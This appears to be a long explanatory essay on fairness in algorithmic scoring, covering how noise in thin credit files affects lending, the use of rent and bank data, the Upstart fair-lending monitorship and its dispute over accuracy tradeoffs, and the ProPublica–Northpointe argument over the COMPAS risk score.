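A short credit history is weak evidence of how reliably someone pays, because careful and careless payers look alike at first. Suppose one person misses 2 percent of monthly payments and another misses 10 percent. After six months, the first has an 89 percent chance of a spotless record and the second a 53 percent chance. After five years, the chances are 30 percent and 0.2 percent, so a spotless record by then is strong evidence of a careful payer.

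The repetition test would miss this kind of noise because the same file always produces the same score. The errors differ from person to person, so some careful payers look risky and some careless ones look safe.

### Equal quality, unequal approval

An invented example shows what such noise does. Two groups of loan applicants have the same true quality, θ, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The lender sees only a score:

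s = θ + u

The noise u averages zero in both groups, so the score is unbiased. Its variance v is 0.25 for people with long files and 1 for people with short ones. A lender that knows this will not take scores at face value, since an extreme score from a short file is often luck. Its best estimate of an applicant's quality is

E[θ | s] = s / (1 + v)

A score of 1 therefore implies an expected quality of 0.8 for someone with a long file and 0.5 for someone with a short one. If the lender approves everyone whose expected quality exceeds a cutoff c, the share it approves is

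1 − Φ(c√(1 + v))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Cutoff | Approved, long files | Approved, short files | True quality above the cutoff, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 24.0% | 30.9% |
| −0.5 | 71.2% | 76.0% | 69.1% |

The order reverses because noise pulls the lender's estimates toward the average, 0, so few people with short files look much better or much worse than that. The lender therefore approves a smaller share of them than of people with long files when the cutoff is above the average, and a larger share when it is below.

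A lender can approve people with short files at a higher rate and still judge them poorly. With the cutoff at −0.5, an applicant whose true quality is −1 has a 50 percent chance of approval with a short file and a 23 percent chance with a long one. Some of these applicants will get loans they can't repay. With the cutoff at 0.5, an applicant whose true quality is 1 has a 50 percent chance of approval with a short file and a 77 percent chance with a long one.

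The lender could equalize the approval rates at 28.8 percent by lowering the cutoff for short files from 0.5 to about 0.40. A good applicant with a short file would then have a 58 percent chance of approval, up from 50 but still well short of 77. The lower cutoff wouldn't help the lender tell which applicants with short files will repay. The lender would also accept some of them who look worse than people it rejects from the other group. The same tradeoff between accuracy and smaller group gaps recurs in the dispute over the online lender Upstart.

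### Thin files or a badly fitted model

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this problem in the American mortgage market. They linked credit records for 50 million people, from 2009 to 2017, with property records and marketing data. They inferred racial or ethnic minority status from names and addresses, and classified people in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

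Because nobody can see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, the researchers checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on another loan, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. More than 90 percent of applicants had such a loan. The researchers measured the accuracy of a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, by its AUC, which is how often the score ranks someone who kept up with payments above someone who did not. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

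A badly fitted model could cause such a gap. If late payments meant something different in minority borrowers' files, a formula fitted mostly to white borrowers would score those borrowers less accurately. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts about each. Training separate models for each group did little to narrow the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in a shared model.

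The contents of the files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted in the past. The researchers sorted applicants' files into nine kinds, by thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. Differences between groups in how common each kind was explained 46 to 53 percent of the accuracy gaps.

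Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. If that is right, part of the noise comes from events that have not happened yet, and more data on past borrowing would not remove it.

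### How much of the approval gap is noise

To find out what the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of a lender much like the one in the example. Their lender combines the credit score, s₁, with everything else it knows, s₂, such as the applicant's debts relative to income:

expected quality = (h₁s₁ + h₂s₂ + h₀μ) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

Here μ is the average quality in the applicant's group. Each h is a precision, which is 1 divided by a variance. The precisions h₁ and h₂ describe the two sources of information, and h₀ describes how much people in the group vary. The less precise the information, the more the estimate depends on the group's average.

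Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the borrowers were who had only just been approved. Banks lend more freely before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas, and the extra loans show how such borrowers perform. If these borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, the bank's information must separate risks well. From this and other evidence, they estimated that the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

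They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for minority applicants and others. In the original estimates, lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and more than 50 percent of others. Equal precision raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and removed about half of the gap.

The paper's abstract reports "approximately half" for disadvantaged groups in general, but low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points. Better scores would have led lenders to approve more good risks in this group, but also to reject bad risks they had been approving. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker measurable effect on lending to that group. The model also assumes that lenders know how precise each group's scores are, although the law bars them from using race.

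### What later studies confirmed and revised

Albanesi and Vamossy dispute the claim that a better model cannot help. They trained a machine learning model on credit reports from a national sample of one million households and compared it with a widely used score. The table gives the AUC of each. "Minority areas" are ZIP codes where most residents are Black or Hispanic.

| Borrowers | Conventional score | Machine learning model |
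|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Minority areas | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

Their model narrowed both gaps by more than half, mainly because it did better with thin files and files showing past defaults. The conventional score was therefore not using all the information it had. The two studies used different samples, since Blattner and Nelson looked only at mortgage applicants, so both may be right about the people they studied. They also agree that the same facts predict default in every group, which is why separate models add little. Even a better model cannot use payments that nobody recorded. Albanesi and Vamossy still found lower accuracy for poorer borrowers and minority areas, and they suggest that more informative data could improve it further.

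Reducing noise in credit scores would not eliminate the gap between white and Black Americans' averages. A much larger study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. About 91 percent of Americans had a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race or parents' income. Yet in 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. The main reason for the gap was late payment in early adulthood, most often on phone, television and utility bills that had gone to debt collectors.

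Bakker and colleagues also found that scores understate group differences in later repayment. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people and 47 percent of white people fell behind in the next four years. Noise can produce this pattern, just as it could explain part of the health gap at the hospital, so the pattern doesn't rule out the idea that scores are unfair to Black borrowers. Blattner and Nelson reproduced it in simulations with a noisy but unbiased score and groups that had different default rates. The understatement was largest for people in their early to mid-20s, whose files are short, which fits that explanation. The understatement also means that better information would lower some people's scores.

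Short credit histories seem to hold back immigrants who are good borrowers. They arrive with no American credit history, however well they paid their debts elsewhere. Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins (2025), in *Immigration and Credit in America*, found that immigrants aged 30 had an average credit score 27 points higher than other 30-year-olds in the same ZIP code, but were still less likely to have had a car loan or mortgage by 37. Some may have wanted fewer loans, but it is harder to explain in this way the lasting differences in access to credit that the researchers found between immigrants of the same age who had arrived one year apart.

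### Adding bank and rent records

If the problem is missing information, one remedy is to collect more, such as bank records, which show income, spending and savings even for people who have never borrowed. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested these records on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They compared a standard statistical model with a machine learning model, each with and without bank data, and simulated a cautious lender that accepts a default risk of up to 3 percent.

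| Model and data | AUC | Applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, credit reports only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Standard, with bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit reports only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, with bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

The bank data helped, but much less than the better model did. That supports Albanesi and Vamossy's view that conventional methods waste information. The study is a poor test of whether bank data helps people with thin files, because few people in the sample had thin files. Everyone in the sample had just opened an account, so some lender had already accepted them. Zhao and Cochran think the gains would be larger for people with little or no credit history, but their data can't confirm it. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, which both lend to consumers, supported the study.

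The Federal Reserve warns that many models using such data have not been through a full business cycle, so nobody knows how well they would predict defaults in a recession. The data can also be expensive to buy and inconsistent in quality.

Rent is a promising source of credit data because many people who have never had a loan have paid rent for years. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) estimated from a national survey that about 43 percent of American renters probably have a low score or none and have kept up with their rent. These renters could gain the most if credit bureaus received their payment records. Another 17 percent have a low score or none but have fallen behind, so they might gain a little or see their scores drop. These are estimates of what could happen, since Toh had no credit files and used people's own descriptions of their scores to guess who had a thin file.

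An experiment by the Urban Institute, a research organization, gives more direct evidence. Tenants volunteered, and the researchers had one group's on-time rent payments reported immediately and the other group's four months later (GlobeSt, *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must Have Amenity for Credit Conscious Renters*, 2025). Harati (2025), in *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters*, says that reporting made tenants significantly more likely to have a score and could help raise existing scores. However, volunteers may pay more reliably than other tenants. Toh adds that in earlier studies many participants still had subprime scores afterward, probably because some really were risky borrowers.

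Rent data should matter more as lenders begin to use it. In July 2025 a federal regulator ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, to accept VantageScore 4.0, a credit score that can take rent into account, according to GlobeSt's *TransUnion Finds Rising Demand for Rent Payment Reporting as Scores Improve* (2025). But a TransUnion survey found that credit bureaus received payment records for only 13 percent of renters that year.

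The experiment reported only on-time payments, and most government programs favor the same approach. This protects tenants, but it gives lenders less information than a full record would. If a tenant paid on time in nine months out of twelve, the record shows those nine payments and omits the other three months. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from leaving out late or missed payments rather than from measuring creditworthiness better.

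Reporting late rent payments as well as on-time ones could improve predictions of default, but landlords also read credit reports. *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022), from the consumer lawyers' group NCLC, warns that full reporting could keep families from finding a home. In September 2020, about one in four Black and Asian renters was behind on rent, compared with one in nine white renters. A lender and a tenants' advocate could agree on how well missed rent predicts default and still disagree about whether a landlord should report it.

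### Privacy and the cost of lending to learn

Bank records can reveal much more than whether someone pays bills, such as medical visits, donations and where the person shops. Bradford (2023) reported in *Give Me Some Credit!* that privacy concerns were one reason lenders made little use of alternative data. The Federal Reserve notes that asking for permission gives consumers more control. But permission means less if people who refuse can't get the loan, and if most reliable payers agree to share their records, lenders may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign.

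Some lenders could use details such as a person's social media posts or type of phone, which may predict repayment without having any clear connection to creditworthiness. Even a strong correlation would not settle whether lenders should be allowed to use such details.

The other way to learn about people with no history is to lend to them and see who repays, but someone has to bear the losses. By the Federal Reserve's figures, a $500 loan repaid in three installments at a 36 percent annual rate brings in about $30 in interest. If a bank makes 1,000 such loans to people with no credit history and 10 percent of them repay nothing, it earns $27,000 from the other 900 and loses $50,000. It is then $23,000 short before paying for staff or software.

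The bank now knows of 900 people who repaid, but once it reports their payments, any competitor that checks their credit knows too. Other banks can then offer them larger and more profitable loans without having shared the loss, so each bank has a reason to wait for another to go first. Blattner and Nelson warn that this exclusion can sustain itself, because people who can't borrow don't build the records they would need to borrow later. A bank could cover the cost by charging its other customers more, or a government could subsidize the first loans, but either way, people would pay for loans they did not take out.

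The 100 borrowers who defaulted are also harmed. Bakker and colleagues sorted people aged 23 to 30 into fifths by their credit scores in 2008. The gap between the second and fourth fifths was 134 points then and still 122 points in 2020. Low scores early on tend to persist, so a bank that lends to someone partly to find out whether they will repay could leave them worse off than if they had no credit record.

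## The dispute over racial gaps in Upstart's lending model

A lender can get better at judging people with short credit histories and still approve some racial groups much less often than others. Upstart, an American company, has run an online lending platform since 2014. Its models use education and other unusual data alongside credit records, partly to reach people with little borrowing history. From 2020 to 2024, Upstart let a law firm test those models under an agreement with two of its critics. The firm found a version that would have narrowed the approval gap between Black and white applicants with a small measured loss of accuracy. Upstart and the firm never agreed on whether that loss was acceptable.

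### From a complaint about colleges to an outside monitor

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other schools. Upstart disputed this. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, shared the concern, and on December 1, 2020 the three organizations signed an agreement that made the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax a neutral monitor of Upstart's lending (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

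Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by their students' average SAT and ACT scores and was grouping them by graduates' incomes instead. It adjusted those incomes so that colleges serving mostly one minority group had the same average as the rest. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10 percent more than the average for such colleges, the college would count as 10 percent above average overall. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results cannot show whether the original complaint was right.

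Relman Colfax published four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024. The reports describe a three-stage process. A model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, and software turns those predictions into an interest rate. If the rate is higher than any eligible lender allows, Upstart turns the applicant down.

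The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close stand-in for race, although it could not check combinations of inputs that form inside the model. It then compared approval rates using a test like the four-fifths rule in hiring, but with a stricter threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.80. Among the groups it could test, only Black applicants fell below the threshold, with an approval rate less than 90% of that for white applicants. The exact ratio is confidential. Differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold for concern.

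The monitor deliberately did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness, so the ratio does not prove that the model treated Black applicants unfairly. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

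In lending, as in hiring, a disparate-impact claim can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. A computer can search for an alternative credit model by repeatedly dropping some inputs, adjusting the training settings, and training a new model. It measures each model's accuracy and racial approval gap. The tester uses race only to measure the gap, never as an input to the new models.

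The tester plots each model on a graph of error against approval ratio. Suppose the current model has an error of 500 and a ratio of 0.80, a second has 504 and 0.85, a third has 506 and 0.84, and a fourth has 515 and 0.91. The third should be rejected because the second has both a lower error and a higher ratio. The fourth remains an option because its ratio is the highest. Once the tester has removed every model that another beats on both measures, the rest form a line along which a smaller gap comes with a higher error, and people still have to choose a point on it.

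The monitor used Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both default and early repayment and whose formula is secret. It concentrated on two of the many alternatives it trained:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
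| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while the lenders and investors who supply the money would have borne the expected loss. The monitor may have overestimated that loss because it had to assume that Upstart's current model was right about every borrower, which counts against any model that disagrees with it.

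Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended a standard for deciding, in future updates, when an alternative model is accurate enough. Upstart rejected that standard but adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including testing for gaps before each update.

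### Was the loss of accuracy real?

Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into equal groups, called folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, measures the error on the fold it left out, and repeats this until it has left out each fold once. The error varies from fold to fold, so the average is uncertain. The monitor put the standard error of that average at 10 points with five folds, meaning a new set of similar loans would give an average within 10 points about 68 percent of the time. It proposed that Upstart accept any less discriminatory model whose average error fell within that range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

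Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. It runs both models on the same folds, at least 15 of them, and tests whether the differences between them could be chance. An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree:

| Fold | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 513 | 3 |
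| 5 | 520 | 527 | 7 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's 505 lies within its range of 493 to 507, and the monitor would accept it. But the alternative did worse on every fold. The average difference of 5 is about seven times its standard error of 0.7, far too large for chance to be a good explanation. This standard error is smaller because comparing the models fold by fold removes the variation that comes from some loans being harder for any model to predict.

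Upstart's method is therefore the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor partly concedes this, saying that its range is meant to show whether a difference would matter in practice. It argues that Upstart accepts at least that much uncertainty whenever it puts a model into use. But Upstart can accept uncertainty about a model's accuracy and still object to replacing it with one that is less accurate on average.

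The range also depends on the amount of testing. With 15 folds instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points instead of 10, though it thought 5 was probably too narrow. Running more tests seems a poor reason to halve the loss a business can be expected to accept. Model 2 would have passed with either range, but only narrowly.

The monitor had better evidence that small losses in accuracy may not matter. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts of that data. Economic conditions and applicants change, so an advantage on old loans can shrink on new ones.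 But the later loans covered only one quarter, and the monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using data that included them, which may have affected the result.

Both sides also measured accuracy only on people to whom Upstart had already lent. This selective-labels problem matters more here than before because an alternative model is meant to approve people whom the current model rejects. The monitor found that all three models overpredicted defaults among loans from 2017 and early 2018, and that Model 4 did so least. Some rejected applicants might therefore have been less likely to default than predicted. Model 2 was probably a little less accurate on Upstart's past borrowers, but nobody knows how the models would compare across all applicants.

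### Guessing each applicant's race

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no record of an applicant's race, so the monitor used estimates that Upstart supplied. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighborhood. The method estimates a 75 percent chance that someone with that surname and address is Black. The monitor would then count this person as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

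The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposed correction that uses voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place. But even perfectly calibrated probabilities can understate a gap. For example, a lender might have 2,000 applicants, all Black or white. Half of them each have a 75 percent chance of being Black, and the other half each have a 25 percent chance. If the lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants, wherever they live, it approves 45 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second. Weighting each person by these probabilities gives estimated approval rates of 47.5 percent for Black applicants and 52.5 percent for white applicants. The true ratio is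 0.67, but the estimated ratio is just over 0.90, so a tester using the monitor's threshold would not look for an alternative.

Real surnames and addresses are often more informative than these. If approval also varied with neighborhood, the error could be smaller or run the other way. But Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that the method understated racial gaps in small-business loan approval by 43 percent. Upstart's true gap may likewise be wider than the monitor measured, although the 43 percent figure may not apply to personal loans.

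Errors in estimated race could also mislead the search for a better model. A search that selects models by their effect on applicants estimated to be Black might select one that mainly helps applicants who have distinctive surnames or live in segregated neighborhoods. Asking borrowers for their race would reduce this problem. In the final report, the monitor, Upstart and both advocacy groups recommended public data on personal loans that would include self-reported demographic information, as mortgage data already do.

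### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Suppose better data settled both measurement questions, so that everyone knew each applicant's race, how many more Black applicants Model 2 would approve, and that it would lower lenders' profits by exactly 3.6 percent. Upstart could still refuse to adopt the model over its critics' objections. Under the full-knowledge test, that would be a value disagreement.

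Upstart has a serious argument for refusing. It sells itself on making the most accurate predictions it can, and it depends on money from lenders and investors, who can go elsewhere if loans perform worse than promised. A bank that lends its own deposits might absorb a loss that would drive away Upstart's partners. Looser approval can also hurt borrowers. Model 4 would have wrongly rejected fewer people who would repay, but it would also have approved more people who would default.

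The monitor replies that a model built to minimize one kind of error will usually beat any alternative on that error. If a lender rejects every alternative with a measurable loss, it will rarely adopt any, and even an elaborate search could become "window-dressing." Some other lenders tolerate larger drops, such as a 5 percent decline in a standard measure of accuracy, because they would not rebuild a model over such a drop. Upstart told the monitor that its stricter approach could still reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

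Neither side had to say how much lost performance a smaller racial gap was worth, because they argued about statistics instead. The monitor reasoned that a model within the range involves no loss of performance, so nobody had to justify asking lenders to accept one. Upstart's test rejects any alternative that is measurably worse, so Upstart never had to explain why no measurable loss is acceptable. Yet Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it updates a model for its own purposes, so it evidently has some idea of which differences are worth acting on.

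Upstart and its critics could have agreed, before seeing the results, on how much expected profit lenders should give up for a given rise in the approval ratio. More testing would then have shown which models met those terms. Upstart might have refused to give up any profit, but its critics would then have known that they were arguing about its priorities.

They would also have had to decide which outcome the model should predict accurately. Model 2 predicted default essentially as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error probably came mostly from predicting early repayment. Someone who pays off a loan early is a reliable borrower by most people's standards, but the lender collects less interest. Model 2 may therefore have lost almost no accuracy as a measure of creditworthiness, though it lost more as a measure of the cash a loan will bring in. The monitor notes that the law has not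 settled which business interests count as legitimate in lending.

Upstart proposed a different remedy, a special purpose credit program that would give lower rates to applicants from disadvantaged areas. The program would have left the model's predictions unchanged and made the subsidy explicit. American law allows such programs under certain conditions, and Upstart's lending partners could have chosen whether to join. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on the program or endorse it, but took no position on its merits.

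### Who decides under federal law

When the monitoring began, Upstart was also subject to a 2020 letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that required it to research less discriminatory models that met its business needs. In return, Upstart had some protection from fair-lending charges over its algorithm. The CFPB ended the arrangement in June 2022 at Upstart's request, so that the company could change its models without extra review, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022).

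The CFPB has since changed its view of the law. On April 22, 2026, it published a rule declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule removed a test that judged lending practices by their effects, which had been in the CFPB's Regulation B and its earlier versions since 1977. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the change as proposed, effective July 21, 2026. The CFPB had already told Congress it was looking only for intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate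 impact*.

The change matters most for loans like the unsecured personal loans on Upstart's platform. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that disparate-impact claims survive under some state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not those loans. The rule also put new limits on special purpose credit programs, and in June the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to offer them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). A company in Upstart's position now faces less federal pressure to change its model, but it would also find it harder to use the remedy Upstart preferred.

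Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn parts of the rule. Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, one of the two groups that had challenged Upstart (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

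These cases will help decide who gets to choose between models. If the courts uphold the rule, lenders can make that choice for most unsecured loans, except where state law limits them. If the courts strike it down, regulators and judges can overrule lenders. Model 2 would have had the same effects on Black applicants and on lenders' profits either way, and people could still disagree about whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Even the old rule did not specify how much accuracy, if any, a lender had to give up for a less discriminatory model. The test in its official commentary was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means, and a judge could read "as well" to require equal accuracy or to allow a small loss.

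## The COMPAS risk score and whether the two causes can be separated

Upstart and its critics argued over how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a racial gap. The dispute over COMPAS, a score some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is about who should bear the score's errors. COMPAS also predicts arrests rather than crimes, and no measurement can reveal what a defendant will do next year. These limits make it hard to separate values from measurement in this dispute, which people often present as purely a clash of values.

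### Two ways to count the same errors

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica article, that COMPAS is biased against Black people. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) described the analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as "higher risk." They counted a defendant as reoffending if public records showed a new arrest within two years.

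| Label and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended, then compared their COMPAS risk labels by race. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low-risk label.

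Northpointe compared reoffending rates among defendants with the same label. Of those labeled higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, so the label indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

The two calculations are easy to confuse because both start with the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly labeled higher risk. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe's approach divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants labeled higher risk. ProPublica confused the two in its reply to Northpointe, writing that COMPAS had misclassified 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants. The correct figure is 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for white defendants.

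Some critics thought 5 was too low a cutoff. With a cutoff of 8, COMPAS wrongly labeled as high risk 16 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 5 percent of the white ones, so raising the cutoff did not remove the disparity.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a single equation connects the two sides' figures. It has four terms:

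- p, the base rate, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk label.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong labels, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

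FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly labeled high risk | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly labeled high risk | 217 | 173 |
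| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The first group has more reoffenders, so it gets more high-risk labels. In each group, two in five of those labels are wrong, so the first group gets more wrong labels, and these are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Some imbalance in error rates was therefore unavoidable if the label was to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, but the equation does not determine its size. If COMPAS had missed 28 percent of reoffenders in both groups, the white false positive rate would have been about 32 percent, and the gap in false positive rates would have been 13 points instead of 21. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders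 than of Black reoffenders.

Chouldechova calculates that closing the gap by lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while keeping PPV equal, would have meant missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders. The gap could also have been closed by letting PPV differ. If COMPAS had made both kinds of error at the white rates in both groups, 70 percent of Black defendants labeled higher-risk would have reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with that label. A judge who treated everyone with the label alike would then have been harsher on white defendants than their risk justified.

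Conflicting standards are easier to meet together if people accept small differences on every measure. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that tests on 18 real datasets found many models that came close to meeting them all at once. People still have to decide how small the differences must be.

### A dispute about what to equalize

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right, because they measured different things. Their arithmetic was right, but a court still has to choose which measure to equalize across groups. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a choice between values, because they see equal PPV and equal error rates as expressing different understandings of fairness. Equal PPV requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it, while equal error rates require the groups to suffer comparable errors.

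The exchange between the two sides supports this reading. ProPublica agreed that the label was about equally predictive for both groups. Northpointe did not deny the difference in error rates, but called it a natural result of scoring groups with different score distributions, and dismissed the figures on wrong predictions as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency." The dispute was therefore rather like a fixed-facts test, in which people accept the same figures but still want different things.

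Both standards are defensible. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend, and if the same label corresponded to different reoffending rates for Black and white defendants, the judge would have a reason to treat them differently by race. Defendants who will not reoffend are concerned about being wrongly labeled high risk, which is nearly twice as likely for Black defendants as for white ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

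More formulas would not have settled this. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) trace similar arguments about educational and employment tests to the 1960s and 1970s. They prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every fairness criterion on a finite list will still fail some other criterion. That criterion may be one nobody cares about, so the theorem does not prove that every model is unfair in a way that matters. But people still have to decide which differences matter, however many they test for.

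### Would a perfect score end the argument?

One difficulty with calling this a value disagreement is that perfect prediction would resolve it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can satisfy both sides only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. If it predicted perfectly, ProPublica would have no errors to compare and Northpointe's label would always be right.

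A score with no false positives could still violate the requirement of Kleinberg and colleagues that every score have the same meaning in each group. If PPV is 1, the equation gives a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if the score misses 35 percent of reoffenders. But with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, 26 percent of low-risk people in the first group would then reoffend, compared with 19 percent in the second.

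In the full-knowledge test, we suppose that everyone knows every relevant fact, which here includes who will reoffend. The COMPAS dispute would then disappear, so by a literal reading of the test, it is not a value disagreement.

The test should instead be limited to facts that someone could know when the decision is made. Two merchants who share a ship can disagree about who should pay if it sinks. They would have no reason to argue if they knew it would arrive safely, but they do not know, so their disagreement is real. ProPublica and Northpointe likewise disagreed about who should bear the errors of an imperfect prediction, which is a conflict over values even though perfect prediction would have prevented it.

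Other disagreements would remain even if the score were perfect. A perfect score would label 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in Broward County high risk, and someone who wants equal shares of each group to go free would object. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no score can equalize those shares and also mean the same thing in both groups. Others think courts should not detain people for crimes they have not yet committed, however certain the prediction.

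### Exact risks and unequal errors

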